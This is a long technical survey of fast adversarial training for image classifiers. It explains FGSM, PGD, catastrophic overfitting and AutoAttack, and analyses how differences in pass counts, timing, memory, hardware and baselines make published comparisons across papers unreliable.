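# How to compare fast adversarial training methods fairly when their time and memory costs differ

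## Fast adversarial training, catastrophic overfitting and the meaning of a fair comparison

Fast adversarial training trains image classifiers to resist adversarial examples with a fraction of the usual computation. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Ordinary adversarial training attacks every batch of training images and then trains the network on the altered versions. This works, but it can take ten times as long as normal training. The fast methods replace the long attack with a very short one. However, they can all suffer a sudden loss of robustness during training, called catastrophic overfitting. Researchers have published dozens of remedies since 2020, but these differ in both their effectiveness and the time and memory they need, so it is hard to say which is best.

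### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Training should find the network weights that do best when an adversary changes every image in the worst permitted way:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

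Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The perturbation $\delta$ is the adversary's change to the image. The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

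The outer minimisation is ordinary training by gradient descent, while the inner maximisation is the computationally demanding part. Finding the exact worst perturbation is NP-hard, so no efficient general procedure is known, and in practice every method uses an attack that finds a fairly bad perturbation instead.

The cheapest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced together with the first adversarial training based on it:

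$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. If the loss were a linear function of the image, this would be the best possible attack. FGSM raises the loss a lot because an image has thousands of pixel values, and the effects of the small changes add up.

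Real networks are only roughly linear, and only close to the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ clips any value outside the limit back to its edge. PGD-10 means PGD with ten steps. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255. They also found some evidence that PGD solves the inner problem reasonably well. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly.

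PGD training takes longer than FGSM training because each attack step needs a pass, which is one forward and backward computation through the network, and the steps must run one after another. PGD-10 training takes ten passes per batch for the attack and one for the weight update, while FGSM training takes two in total. Researchers call PGD training "multi-step" and FGSM training "single-step".

### Measuring robustness

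Researchers also use attacks to test trained models. Clean accuracy is the share of test images a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A weak attack makes any model look robust, so robust accuracy is only as trustworthy as the attack used to measure it.

PGD can be too weak to measure robustness reliably. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced some of its failures to the fixed step size and others to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic, so PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing one published model's raw outputs by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, restored the gradients and lowered the robust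 accuracy measured with PGD.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks without any tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss unaffected by rescaling the model's logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become the usual benchmark, although many papers on fast training still give PGD scores more prominence.

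### Catastrophic overfitting

Mądry and colleagues reported that networks trained with FGSM at larger perturbation limits had no robustness against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) later found, in *Fast Is Better than Free*, that this failure happens suddenly, partway through training, and named it catastrophic overfitting.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, for example, Pan (2026) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and tested it after every epoch. Validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the whole fall happened within 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse. Anyone watching only the training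 loss and clean accuracy would have thought the run was going well.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a similar run in which, during catastrophic overfitting, PGD accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

How can a network resist a large step and fail against small ones? The usual answer is geometric. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, followed the loss along the FGSM direction and found that, after the collapse, the full-size step left an image correctly classified while a shorter step in the same direction changed the label. FGSM jumps over the vulnerable stretch; PGD, with its smaller steps, lands in it. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, saw the same thing from another side: a collapsed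 network could do badly against FGSM steps of 2/255 and well against steps of 6/255. Once the surface has bent like this, the training attack stops producing difficult examples, and the network is in effect training on clean images. That would account for the rising clean accuracy, and for how rarely a run recovers. (It can happen. One of Kim and colleagues' runs collapsed around epoch 22, regained its robustness from about epoch 45, and collapsed for good after epoch 72.)

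In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) define catastrophic overfitting more generally, as overfitting to whichever weaker attack the training uses. They also produced it with a single-step attack other than FGSM. Counting collapsed runs requires a more precise rule, such as Pan's, which counts a collapse when validation PGD-10 accuracy drops by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. This kind of rule misses slower or partial failures.

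### The families of remedies

The simplest response is to stop training just before the collapse, but this leaves the network undertrained. Most remedies change the attack or the loss instead. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, wrote most single-step attacks in one general form:

$$\delta = \psi\Big(\eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta), y)\big)\Big)$$

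The attack starts from a perturbation $\eta$, which is zero in plain FGSM. It takes one step of size $\alpha$ and then applies $\psi$, which either clips the result to the perturbation limit or leaves it unchanged.

Using a random start is the change that adds the least computation. Wong and colleagues' FGSM-RS draws $\eta$ uniformly from within the limit, takes a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ and clips the result. De Jorge and colleagues' N-FGSM draws stronger noise, by default up to $2\varepsilon$, and does not clip. Researchers still disagree about why randomness helps. Wong and colleagues thought that it exposed the network to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion disagreed, because a random start followed by clipping also makes the average perturbation smaller. Plain FGSM with its step cut to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM-RS when both stopped early (45.35% against 45.60%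 accuracy under PGD). But N-FGSM produces larger perturbations than FGSM-RS and collapses less readily, so smaller perturbations cannot fully explain the benefit either.

FGSM-PGI, from *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), starts each attack from stored perturbations. These can come from the previous batch, from the same images in the previous epoch, or from a running combination over all earlier epochs. The full method also adds a penalty that keeps the network's predictions consistent.

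Regularisation discourages a bent loss surface by adding a term to the loss. GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, rewards a high cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 where the loss is linear. Training on this term is slow because it requires differentiating a gradient. GAT penalises the Euclidean distance between the network's outputs on the clean and the perturbed image. NuAT penalises the nuclear norm of those differences, a measure of their overall size across a whole batch.

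Some methods replace the fixed step size with an adaptive one. Kim and colleagues test several points along the FGSM direction and train on the nearest one that the network misclassifies. SORA sets the step size from an estimate of the loss's curvature.

Free-AT, or "free" adversarial training, instead saves passes by using the same backward computation to update both the perturbation and the weights. It repeats this several times on each batch before moving to the next.

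Some methods don't fit into a single family. LIET removes label information during training to prevent the collapse. FGSM-RS-CS builds on FGSM-RS and is designed to converge more smoothly.

### What makes a comparison unfair

In *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied more than ten fast methods and explained why published scores cannot be used to rank them. The methods were trained under inconsistent settings, and they need different amounts of time and memory. Jia and colleagues also observed that, even among fast methods, those that use more training resources tend to be more robust. A new method may therefore beat an old one partly because it uses more resources.

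Researchers have trained FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 with different settings, which makes their results hard to compare. De Jorge and colleagues trained it for 30 epochs with a learning rate that rises and then falls. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used 200 epochs and cut the rate at fixed points. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, used 100 epochs and added label smoothing, which softens the target labels, and weight averaging, which tests a running average of the weights. Pan and Yao describe a "crisis of comparability". One remedy, which they used, is to train every method with the same recipe, but a shared recipe may still favor some methods. Wong and colleagues found that Free-AT gained less from the rising-and-falling schedule than FGSM or PGD training did.

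Unequal cost is the harder problem, because "the same budget" has at least five meanings.

Equal epochs means that every method goes through the training set the same number of times. This comparison shows which training rule gives the most robust network when the data and schedule are fixed. But methods can do very different amounts of work per epoch, so Pan and Yao report training time and peak memory alongside their scores. The word "epoch" is also used inconsistently. Wong and colleagues count 92 epochs for one Free-AT run on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, but the run replayed each batch four times, so it went through the data only 23 times.

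Giving every method the same number of passes fixes the amount of gradient computation. The comparison then shows which method makes the best use of each gradient, and the result does not depend on the machine. De Jorge and colleagues compare the methods' computation this way. Researchers who count passes need conventions for counting work that is not a standard pass, such as GradAlign's second derivative or Kim and colleagues' forward-only checks.

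Someone with one graphics card and one night needs to know which method will produce the best model by morning, and comparing methods at equal training time comes closer to answering that. The answer holds for that card, code and numerical precision. The experimenter also has to plan each run to fit the time limit from the start, because learning rates usually fall towards zero at the end of a run, and cutting a slow method off halfway would test an unfinished model. Wong and colleagues instead fixed a target of 45% robust accuracy, found the smallest number of epochs each method needed to reach it, and compared the times.

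Memory limits which methods can run on a given device, so the comparison is among the methods that fit. This limit matters most for methods that start from stored perturbations. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) points out that these perturbations need no extra gradient computation but do need extra storage. Storing one for every image takes as many values as the training set itself, so an equal-time comparison can miss a memory requirement that decides whether the method fits.

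A comparison at equal total compute counts all the compute used to get a usable model, including trial runs to choose settings and runs that collapsed. This is the right comparison for someone starting on a new dataset, where no published settings apply. Teymourian and colleagues argue that tuning a method separately for each dataset and network defeats the purpose of fast training, and they keep SORA's settings fixed throughout. Their argument has some merit, because a method that takes half as long per run but needs five trial runs to find a safe setting takes longer overall than one that needs no tuning. Similarly, a method that collapses in half its runs needs two attempts, on average, for each usable model.

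## What each method costs, by counting and by measurement

Every budget described so far needs a figure for how much computation or time a training run takes. Researchers either count the passes through the network or time the run, though the time also includes work unrelated to the method, such as loading images. Counts and times agree closely in some published tables and poorly in others, and a poor match sometimes reveals that two papers ran different procedures under the same name.

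### Counting passes

Ordinary training takes one pass per batch, FGSM training two and PGD-K training K+1. The random noise in FGSM-RS and N-FGSM adds almost nothing.

Free-AT uses each pass for both the attack and the weight update, so replaying a batch m times takes m passes and updates the weights m times.

Methods that penalise differences between outputs take more passes. With GAT and NuAT, the gradient of the training loss has to flow through the outputs for both the clean and the perturbed image, so the update takes two passes instead of one. Both methods also use their penalty in the attack, where the clean output is a constant and needs only a forward computation. This adds roughly a third of a pass, since going backward takes about twice as long as going forward. The total is between 3⅓ and 4 passes, depending on how efficient the code is. FGSM-PGI and LIET penalise the difference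 between the outputs at the attack's starting point and end point, and take about three passes.

GradAlign has no agreed pass count, because it differentiates a gradient. Its measured time is equivalent to 5.6 to 7 passes, if FGSM training counts as two.

The table compares these counts with measured training times from three papers, all on CIFAR-10 with 18-layer residual networks. Each measured time is a multiple of the time for single-step training in the same paper, which is FGSM-RS in the first two papers and plain FGSM in the third.

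| Method | Passes per batch | Predicted ratio | Wong and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Pan and Yao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or FGSM-RS | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PGD-K | K+1 | (K+1)/2 | 4.1 (K=7) | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Free-AT, m replays | m | m/2 | 4.1 (m=8) | 4.2 (m=8) | 1.0 |
| FGSM-PGI | 3 | 1.5 | – | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| NuAT | 3⅓ to 4 | 1.7 to 2 | – | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| GAT | 3⅓ to 4 | 1.7 to 2 | – | 2.1 | 1.4 |
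| GradAlign | no agreed count | – | – | 3.5 | 2.8 |

### Where the counts fit and where they don't

The pass counts closely match the times that Wong and colleagues measured. An epoch took 104.94 seconds with PGD-7, 25.36 with FGSM-RS and 13.08 with Free-AT, counting each Free-AT replay as a separate epoch. These epochs use eight, two and one passes respectively, so each pass took 13.1, 12.7 and 13.1 seconds.

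Jia and colleagues in effect tested the pass count for output penalties directly. Adding GAT's penalty to the training loss of a single-step method raised its training time from 51 minutes to 73, and adding it to the attack as well raised it to 102. NuAT's penalty gave the same two times. Counting two, three and four passes predicts 51, 76.5 and 102 minutes. FGSM-PGI with its stored starting points but without its penalty took 51 minutes, the same as FGSM-RS, and the complete method took 73. So the penalty accounts for essentially all of the extra time, and the stored perturbations take up memory instead.

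The ratios from Pan and Yao are all lower than the counts predict. Fixed work is one reason. Every method has to load and augment the images, copy them to the graphics card and update the weights. If this takes as long as $c$ passes per batch, a method with $p$ passes takes

$$\frac{p+c}{2+c}$$

times as long as FGSM training. The larger $c$ is, the closer every ratio gets to 1, and slow methods look cheaper than they are.

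Validation can add to $c$. Pan and Yao keep the saved model with the best PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out CIFAR images, and on the benchmark's project page they place this validation in the training phase. They don't say whether their timing includes it. If it does, and validation follows every epoch, the attack adds 10,000 image passes per epoch to the 98,000 that FGSM training needs for its 49,000 images. That is about 10% more for FGSM and 2% more for PGD-10. Testing both the ordinary and the averaged weights would double these figures.

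The other reason could be the number of PGD steps, which Pan and Yao do not report. Their PGD training took 6,954 seconds on CIFAR-10, against 1,996 for FGSM, a ratio of 3.5. With ten steps, the expected ratio is 5.5, and fixed work would have to take as long as 1.6 passes per batch, or about 45% of an FGSM run, to bring it down to 3.5. With seven steps, the expected ratio is 4, and fixed work equal to 0.4 of a pass would be enough. Seven steps would also mean that each pass took about 870 seconds over the whole run, so a three-pass method should take about 2,600 seconds. LIET took 2,605 and FGSM-PGI 2,647. Seven steps therefore looks more likely, but ten steps with heavy fixed work could produce much the same times. This matters to anyone who quotes the benchmark for how much time fast training saves, because the saving depends on how many steps the slow method used.

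A method's settings can also change its cost. For example, Kim and colleagues' method of testing several points took 1.5 times as long as FGSM-RS in Jia and colleagues' experiments, but 1.1 times as long as FGSM in the benchmark.

### Why an epoch is not a unit of cost

Wong and colleagues needed 10 epochs of PGD-7 or 80 epochs of Free-AT to reach their target of 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which took 17.49 and 17.44 minutes respectively. The times are nearly equal because both runs made 80 passes per training image. PGD-7 made eight passes per image in each epoch, while each Free-AT epoch was a single replay, with one pass per image.

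Even with a single method, epochs can take different amounts of time within the same run. In Wong and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, FGSM training started with small images and moved to larger ones. An epoch took 23 minutes in the first phase, 66 in the second and 114 in the third.

Reported training times disagree most for Free-AT. Jia and colleagues measured 215 minutes, about 4.2 times as long as FGSM-RS. Pan and Yao measured 1,979 seconds in their benchmark, slightly less than plain FGSM. Different graphics cards could not explain such a large difference between the two ratios, so the runs must have involved different amounts of computation.

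Jia and colleagues report eight replays and a default of 110 epochs for Free-AT, and they almost certainly replayed every batch eight times in all 110 epochs. This makes 880 passes per image, against 220 for FGSM-RS, so Free-AT should take 4 times as long to train. The measured ratio was 4.2 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Wong and colleagues' description of the algorithm instead divides the number of epochs by the number of replays. Under that rule, Free-AT would have made only 110 passes per image and should have taken about 26 minutes. Because Jia and colleagues didn't reduce the number of epochs, their Free-AT networks received eight times as many weight updates as their FGSM-RS networks.

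The benchmark fits neither rule as well. Pan and Yao trained every method for 100 epochs but give no replay count for Free-AT. If they divided the epochs by the number of replays, each image got 100 passes, and Free-AT should have taken between half and three quarters of FGSM's time, depending on the fixed work. Eight replays in each of 100 epochs would have taken far longer than the measured time. Either two replays per batch for 100 epochs or eight replays for 25 epochs would match it. A slow data loader could also have made a one-pass method take as long as a two-pass method, by leaving the graphics card idle in both cases.

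So "Free-AT" refers to a different amount of training in each of these papers. Taking its compute from one paper and its accuracy from another would combine figures from different runs. Authors could remove the ambiguity by reporting the number of replays and how many times the run went through the data.

### Memory

Adding passes to a PGD attack doesn't require more memory, because the attack steps run one after another and can reuse the same space. In Pan and Yao's measurements on CIFAR-10, PGD training with weight averaging peaked at 1.39 GB, the same as FGSM training, but took 3.5 times as long.

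One of the two main sources of extra memory use is the intermediate results that the network stores for the backward computation. GAT and NuAT store them for two versions of each image, and both peaked at 1.90 GB on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images, they needed about 6.6 GB, compared with 4.56 GB for FGSM. Smaller batches would reduce this memory use.

The second source is stored perturbations, and smaller batches don't help with those. For $N$ training images with $d$ values each, and $a$ stored numbers per value at the usual four bytes,

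$$\text{storage} = N \times d \times 4 \times a \ \text{bytes}.$$

The benchmark trains on 49,000 CIFAR images with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each, so storing one perturbation per image takes 0.60 GB in total. Tiny-ImageNet has 98,000 training images with 12,288 values each, so storing their perturbations takes 4.8 GB.

Under Jia and colleagues' update rule, FGSM-PGI keeps two arrays from epoch to epoch: the starting perturbation for each image and a running sum of past gradient signs. Together they take 1.2 GB on CIFAR and 9.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet.

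On CIFAR-10, FGSM-PGI's measured peak was 2.54 GB, which is 1.15 GB more than FGSM's and very close to the prediction. On Tiny-ImageNet, its peak was 18.57 GB, which is 14 GB more than FGSM's. Two arrays account for less than 10 GB of that difference, and a third would account for most of the rest. FGSM-PCO, another memory-heavy method in the benchmark, had the same peak as FGSM-PGI on CIFAR-10 but needed 4.7 GB less on Tiny-ImageNet, almost exactly the size of one array. Perhaps the code makes a temporary copy while it updates the stored values, but this is only a guess, because a third array should then have shown up on CIFAR-10 too, and it didn't.

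The algorithm doesn't require the stored values to be on the graphics card. Each training step uses only the values for the current batch, which take up about 13 MB for 128 Tiny-ImageNet images. The full arrays could stay in the computer's main memory, with the program copying each batch's values to the card and back. This would move 9.6 GB in each direction per epoch. At 10 GB per second, a realistic speed for an ordinary connection, the copying would take about two seconds, while an epoch of FGSM-PGI on Tiny-ImageNet took 112 seconds. Storing the values at half precision would halve both the memory they use and the amount of data copied.

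The 18.57 GB figure therefore describes one implementation. It matters to someone who wants to run that code unchanged on a 16 GB card, but it doesn't show that FGSM-PGI can't train on such a card. Memory is a bigger obstacle with much larger datasets. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and at the usual 224 by 224 pixels a single array would take about 770 GB, so two would exceed the main memory of most machines.

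### Noise, hardware and precision

Measured times can differ for reasons other than the amount of computation. On CIFAR-100, Pan and Yao timed N-FGSM at 2,063 seconds and N-AAER at 1,731. N-AAER finished 16% sooner even though it does more work, since it is N-FGSM with an added regularisation term. FGSM-RS-CS, which builds on FGSM-RS, was likewise 4% faster than FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 and 9% faster on CIFAR-100.

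The benchmark gives standard deviations for accuracy but not for time. Comparing its times on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 gives a rough idea of the variation. Each method should take practically the same time on both, because the datasets have the same number of images at the same size and the networks differ only in the final layer. Across the 21 methods, the median difference between the two times is 3.3%. The largest is for LIET, which took 2,605 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 2,344 on CIFAR-100, or 10% less, but FGSM-RS took 9% longer on CIFAR-100. Since some methods were slower on CIFAR-100 and others faster, the labels are unlikely to be the cause. Other programs on the same machine, a busy disk or a hot graphics card could produce differences of this size.

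A gap of less than about 10% between two methods in these tables is weak evidence that one is faster. For most of the two-pass methods, the pass count is a better guide than measured time, since their times differ by little more than the noise. GradAlign and PGD differ from the rest by enough that noise doesn't affect the comparison.

Hardware makes a much larger difference to times in seconds. An epoch of single-step training on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network took Wong and colleagues 25 seconds on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti and Jia and colleagues 28 seconds on a Tesla V100. Pan and Yao, who do not name their card, report about 20 seconds in their benchmark. The network and code matter even more. When Wong and colleagues ran the PGD-7 code published by Mądry and colleagues, which uses a different network, an epoch took 1,456 seconds. Wong and colleagues' own PGD-7 training took 105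 seconds per epoch with the same number of passes.

Numerical precision is easier to overlook. Mixed-precision training does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which suitable graphics cards process faster. On ImageNet, it cut Wong and colleagues' FGSM training time by 17%, from 14.59 to 12.14 hours, and their Free-AT time by 26%, from 52.20 to 38.76 hours. Free-AT therefore took 3.6 times as long as FGSM in single precision and 3.2 times as long in mixed precision. Wong and colleagues list all four times, but their main ImageNet comparison puts FGSM's mixed-precision time beside Free-AT's single-precision time, a ratio of 4.3. About a quarter of that ratio comes from using the faster arithmetic for only FGSM.

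### Cost relative to FGSM training

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, faced the hardware problem when they added their own method, $l^p$-FGSM, to the benchmark. The method adapts the shape of the training perturbation to each image's gradient. They trained it with the benchmark's code on an A100, where an epoch of plain FGSM took 10.0 seconds, half as long as in Pan and Yao's table. If they had compared their times in seconds with the published ones, $l^p$-FGSM would have looked twice as fast as FGSM only because they used a faster GPU.

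Mehouachi and Jabari note that the benchmark does not name its graphics card, and they report every training time as a multiple of FGSM's. They divide the times for their own methods by their own FGSM time, and the published times by the published FGSM time, which cancels out the general speed of each machine. $l^p$-FGSM takes 1.02 times as long as FGSM, which is believable for a method that adds only a few calculations on a gradient it already has. Someone who times a few epochs of FGSM on their own card can multiply by the ratio to get a first estimate for any other method.

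Dividing by the FGSM time doesn't remove noise and can add to it, because any error in that time affects every other figure. Six of the published methods have ratios below 1 on CIFAR-10, which would make them faster than plain FGSM. They include FGSM-RS at 0.95 and N-FGSM at 0.97, although both do everything plain FGSM does and also draw random numbers. The most likely explanation is that the FGSM run happened to be slow. LIET takes 1.31 times as long as FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 1.13 times as long on CIFAR-100, although its work is the same on both. Timing the baseline several times and alternating runs of the methods on one machine would both help.

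The ratios also depend partly on the machine. A faster card shortens the passes but not the time spent loading images, so loading takes up a larger share of the total and the ratios shrink. Numerical precision changes them too, as with Free-AT on ImageNet. Mehouachi and Jabari's results allow one approximate check across machines. They trained a version of FGSM with a noisy start and an output penalty, which needs about the same passes as FGSM-PGI. Its ratio was 1.40 on their card, while the published ratio for FGSM-PGI is 1.33. That difference of 5% is small, but it could reverse the order of many neighbouring methods.

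Dividing by a baseline's time does not remove differences in what the runs contained. Free-AT's ratio is 0.99 in Mehouachi and Jabari's table and 4.2 by Jia and colleagues' times, and no choice of baseline will reconcile them. Expressing the benchmark's PGD time as 3.5 times FGSM's, rather than as 6,954 seconds, still leaves the number of PGD steps unclear. The ratio also leaves out memory. FGSM-PGI and LIET have similar time ratios on CIFAR-10, at 1.33 and 1.31, but on Tiny-ImageNet FGSM-PGI needed 18.57 GB of graphics memory and LIET needed 4.61 GB.

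## Comparisons published by the authors of a method

Most rankings of fast methods come from the papers that introduced them. The authors collect scores for earlier methods and compare them with their own, which usually scores best. This result is weak evidence on its own, because few people publish a method that lost. How the authors obtained the scores for earlier methods matters more, and this varies a great deal between papers.

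### Copied scores and altered networks

The quickest way to get a baseline score is to copy it from an earlier paper. Wong and colleagues did this in their main CIFAR-10 table and said so in footnotes. Their FGSM-RS reached 46.06% robust accuracy, against copied scores of 45.80% for PGD-7 and 46.33% for Free-AT. Both copied scores came from different networks and weaker attacks. Wong and colleagues attacked their own models with 50 PGD steps and 10 restarts, while the copied PGD-7 score came from 20 steps without restarts. Each restart runs the attack again from a new random point, and an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly on every run.

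The copied PGD-7 score was too low, even though it was measured with a weaker attack, which usually raises a baseline's score. When Wong and colleagues retrained PGD-7 with the same speed-up techniques as FGSM-RS, it scored 50.69% under the stronger attack, 4.6 points ahead of FGSM-RS, though it still took several times as long to train. Free-AT's score hardly changed, at 46.18%. The retrained PGD-7 row shows that single-step training had not caught up with PGD training, although someone who read only the copied rows in the same table would conclude that it had.

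Mehouachi and Jabari copied their ImageNet baselines from de Jorge and colleagues. On ImageNet, their $l^p$-FGSM scores 28.35% against 26.28% for N-FGSM at a perturbation limit of 4/255, and 19.79% against 17.12% at 6/255. Copying is understandable when each run takes so long, but it means that different groups trained the new method and the baselines. A gap of two or three points could therefore come from the method or from some detail of the fine-tuning.

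Researchers who retrain the baselines also have to decide which network to use. Jia and colleagues noticed that the code released with NuAT uses a ResNet-18 with an extra ReLU layer in each block (a ReLU sets negative values to zero). They trained NuAT on the standard ResNet-18 instead, so that all methods shared one network, and it scored 48.70% under AutoAttack, close behind FGSM-PGI at 49.00%. Either choice is defensible, because the altered network is the one used in the original NuAT work, while the standard one isolates the effect of the training rule. But results labeled "NuAT, ResNet-18" in two papers may now come from different networks, and Jia and colleagues' footnote gives no figure for how much the extra layers affect accuracy.

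The ranking of methods can depend on the network, even when everyone names the network correctly. Jia and colleagues compared FGSM-PGI with FGSM-SDI, which trains a second network to choose the attack's starting point. On ResNet-18, FGSM-PGI had higher accuracy under AutoAttack, at 49.00% to 47.91%. On the much larger WideResNet-34-10, FGSM-SDI had higher accuracy, at 51.17% to 50.11%.

### Attacks and checkpoints

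The choice of test attack can also change which method scores highest. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single-step method called ETA and compares it with eight fast methods and two multi-step ones. On CIFAR-100, ETA beats both multi-step methods under PGD-50. It scores 33.80%, two points more than LAS-AWP, the better of the two under that attack. Under AutoAttack, LAS-AWP scores 27.23% and ETA 26.36%. ETA also scores lower there than TDAT, the same group's previous method, which gets 26.61%.

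Authors also disagree about which checkpoint of a run to test. Jia and colleagues use the last one in their main tables and put the best one, chosen by PGD-10 accuracy, in a supplement. Gui and colleagues report both, which helps because the ranking can change between them. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-SDI has 15.43% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint, compared with 12.71% for N-FGSM. At the last checkpoint, FGSM-SDI falls to 12.47% while N-FGSM stays at 12.71%. On these numbers, FGSM-SDI is the better choice only for someone who has the compute to test the network after every epoch and keep the best checkpoint.

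### Two tables with the same stated settings

Jia et al. and Gui et al. describe the same training recipe, which allows a rough check of whether agreeing on settings would remove these problems. Both train a ResNet-18 for 110 epochs with a batch size of 128, starting from a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten after epochs 100 and 105. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD-50 at the last checkpoint.

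| Method | Jia and colleagues | Gui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGI | 30.88% | 30.89% |
| FGSM-SDI | 30.08% | 27.72% |
| GAT | 23.00% | 28.30% |
| Free-AT, 8 replays | 22.16% | 24.04% |
| GradAlign | 18.84% | 26.24% |
| FGSM-RS | 0.19% | 21.75% |

FGSM-PGI's results in the two tables match to within a hundredth of a point, but GradAlign's differ by more than seven points, and GAT and FGSM-SDI rank in the opposite order. The stated recipe omits method-specific settings, such as the weight of GradAlign's penalty, and these probably explain some of the differences. Chance could also explain some of them, since neither table reports the spread over repeated runs.

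Chance is almost certainly the main reason the FGSM-RS results vary, because training under this recipe sometimes collapses and sometimes doesn't. Gui and colleagues' paper reports FGSM-RS accuracies of 47.66%, 43.77% and 1.23% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, all under PGD-10 at the last checkpoint. Its main comparison uses 47.66%, the result most favorable to the baseline. Jia and colleagues' paper reports two accuracies for FGSM-RS under AutoAttack, 42.20% in a comparison of starting points and 0.00% in the main table. Their method, FGSM-LAW, which combines an output penalty with selective weight averaging, scores 49.22%, which is 7 points above the first result and 49 above the second.

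This makes FGSM-RS a poor basis for comparison, although nearly every paper includes it. A large margin over a collapsed baseline shows that the new method avoided collapse, but not how it compares with other methods that also avoid it.

### How $l^p$-FGSM lost its lead

Mehouachi and Jabari compared $l^p$-FGSM with N-FGSM in two settings, and each method won in one. Their own setting used WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. The other was the shared protocol from Pan and Yao's benchmark. $l^p$-FGSM needs only one parameter, $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ its training perturbation is the same as FGSM's, and larger values give a gentler attack that makes training less prone to collapse. In each pair of scores, $l^p$-FGSM is listed first and N-FGSM second.

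| | Own setting | Shared protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-28-10 | ResNet-18 |
| Epochs | 30 | 100 |
| Learning rate | cosine, 0.001 to 0.2 | one cycle, peak 0.1 |
| $\beta$ on CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| $\beta$ on CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-50 | **51.31%** / 49.51% | 51.97% / **53.07%** |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | **42.43%** / 41.65% | 46.77% / **47.77%** |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-50 | **32.41%** / 26.71% | 29.86% / **30.35%** |
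| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | – | 24.27% / **24.86%** |

The shared protocol also adds label smoothing, weight averaging and checkpoint selection on validation images, and it removes the dropout of 0.1 used in the authors' own setting. PGD-50 had 10 restarts in that setting. The N-FGSM scores in the right-hand column are the ones Pan and Yao published, while Mehouachi and Jabari trained $l^p$-FGSM themselves with the benchmark's code.

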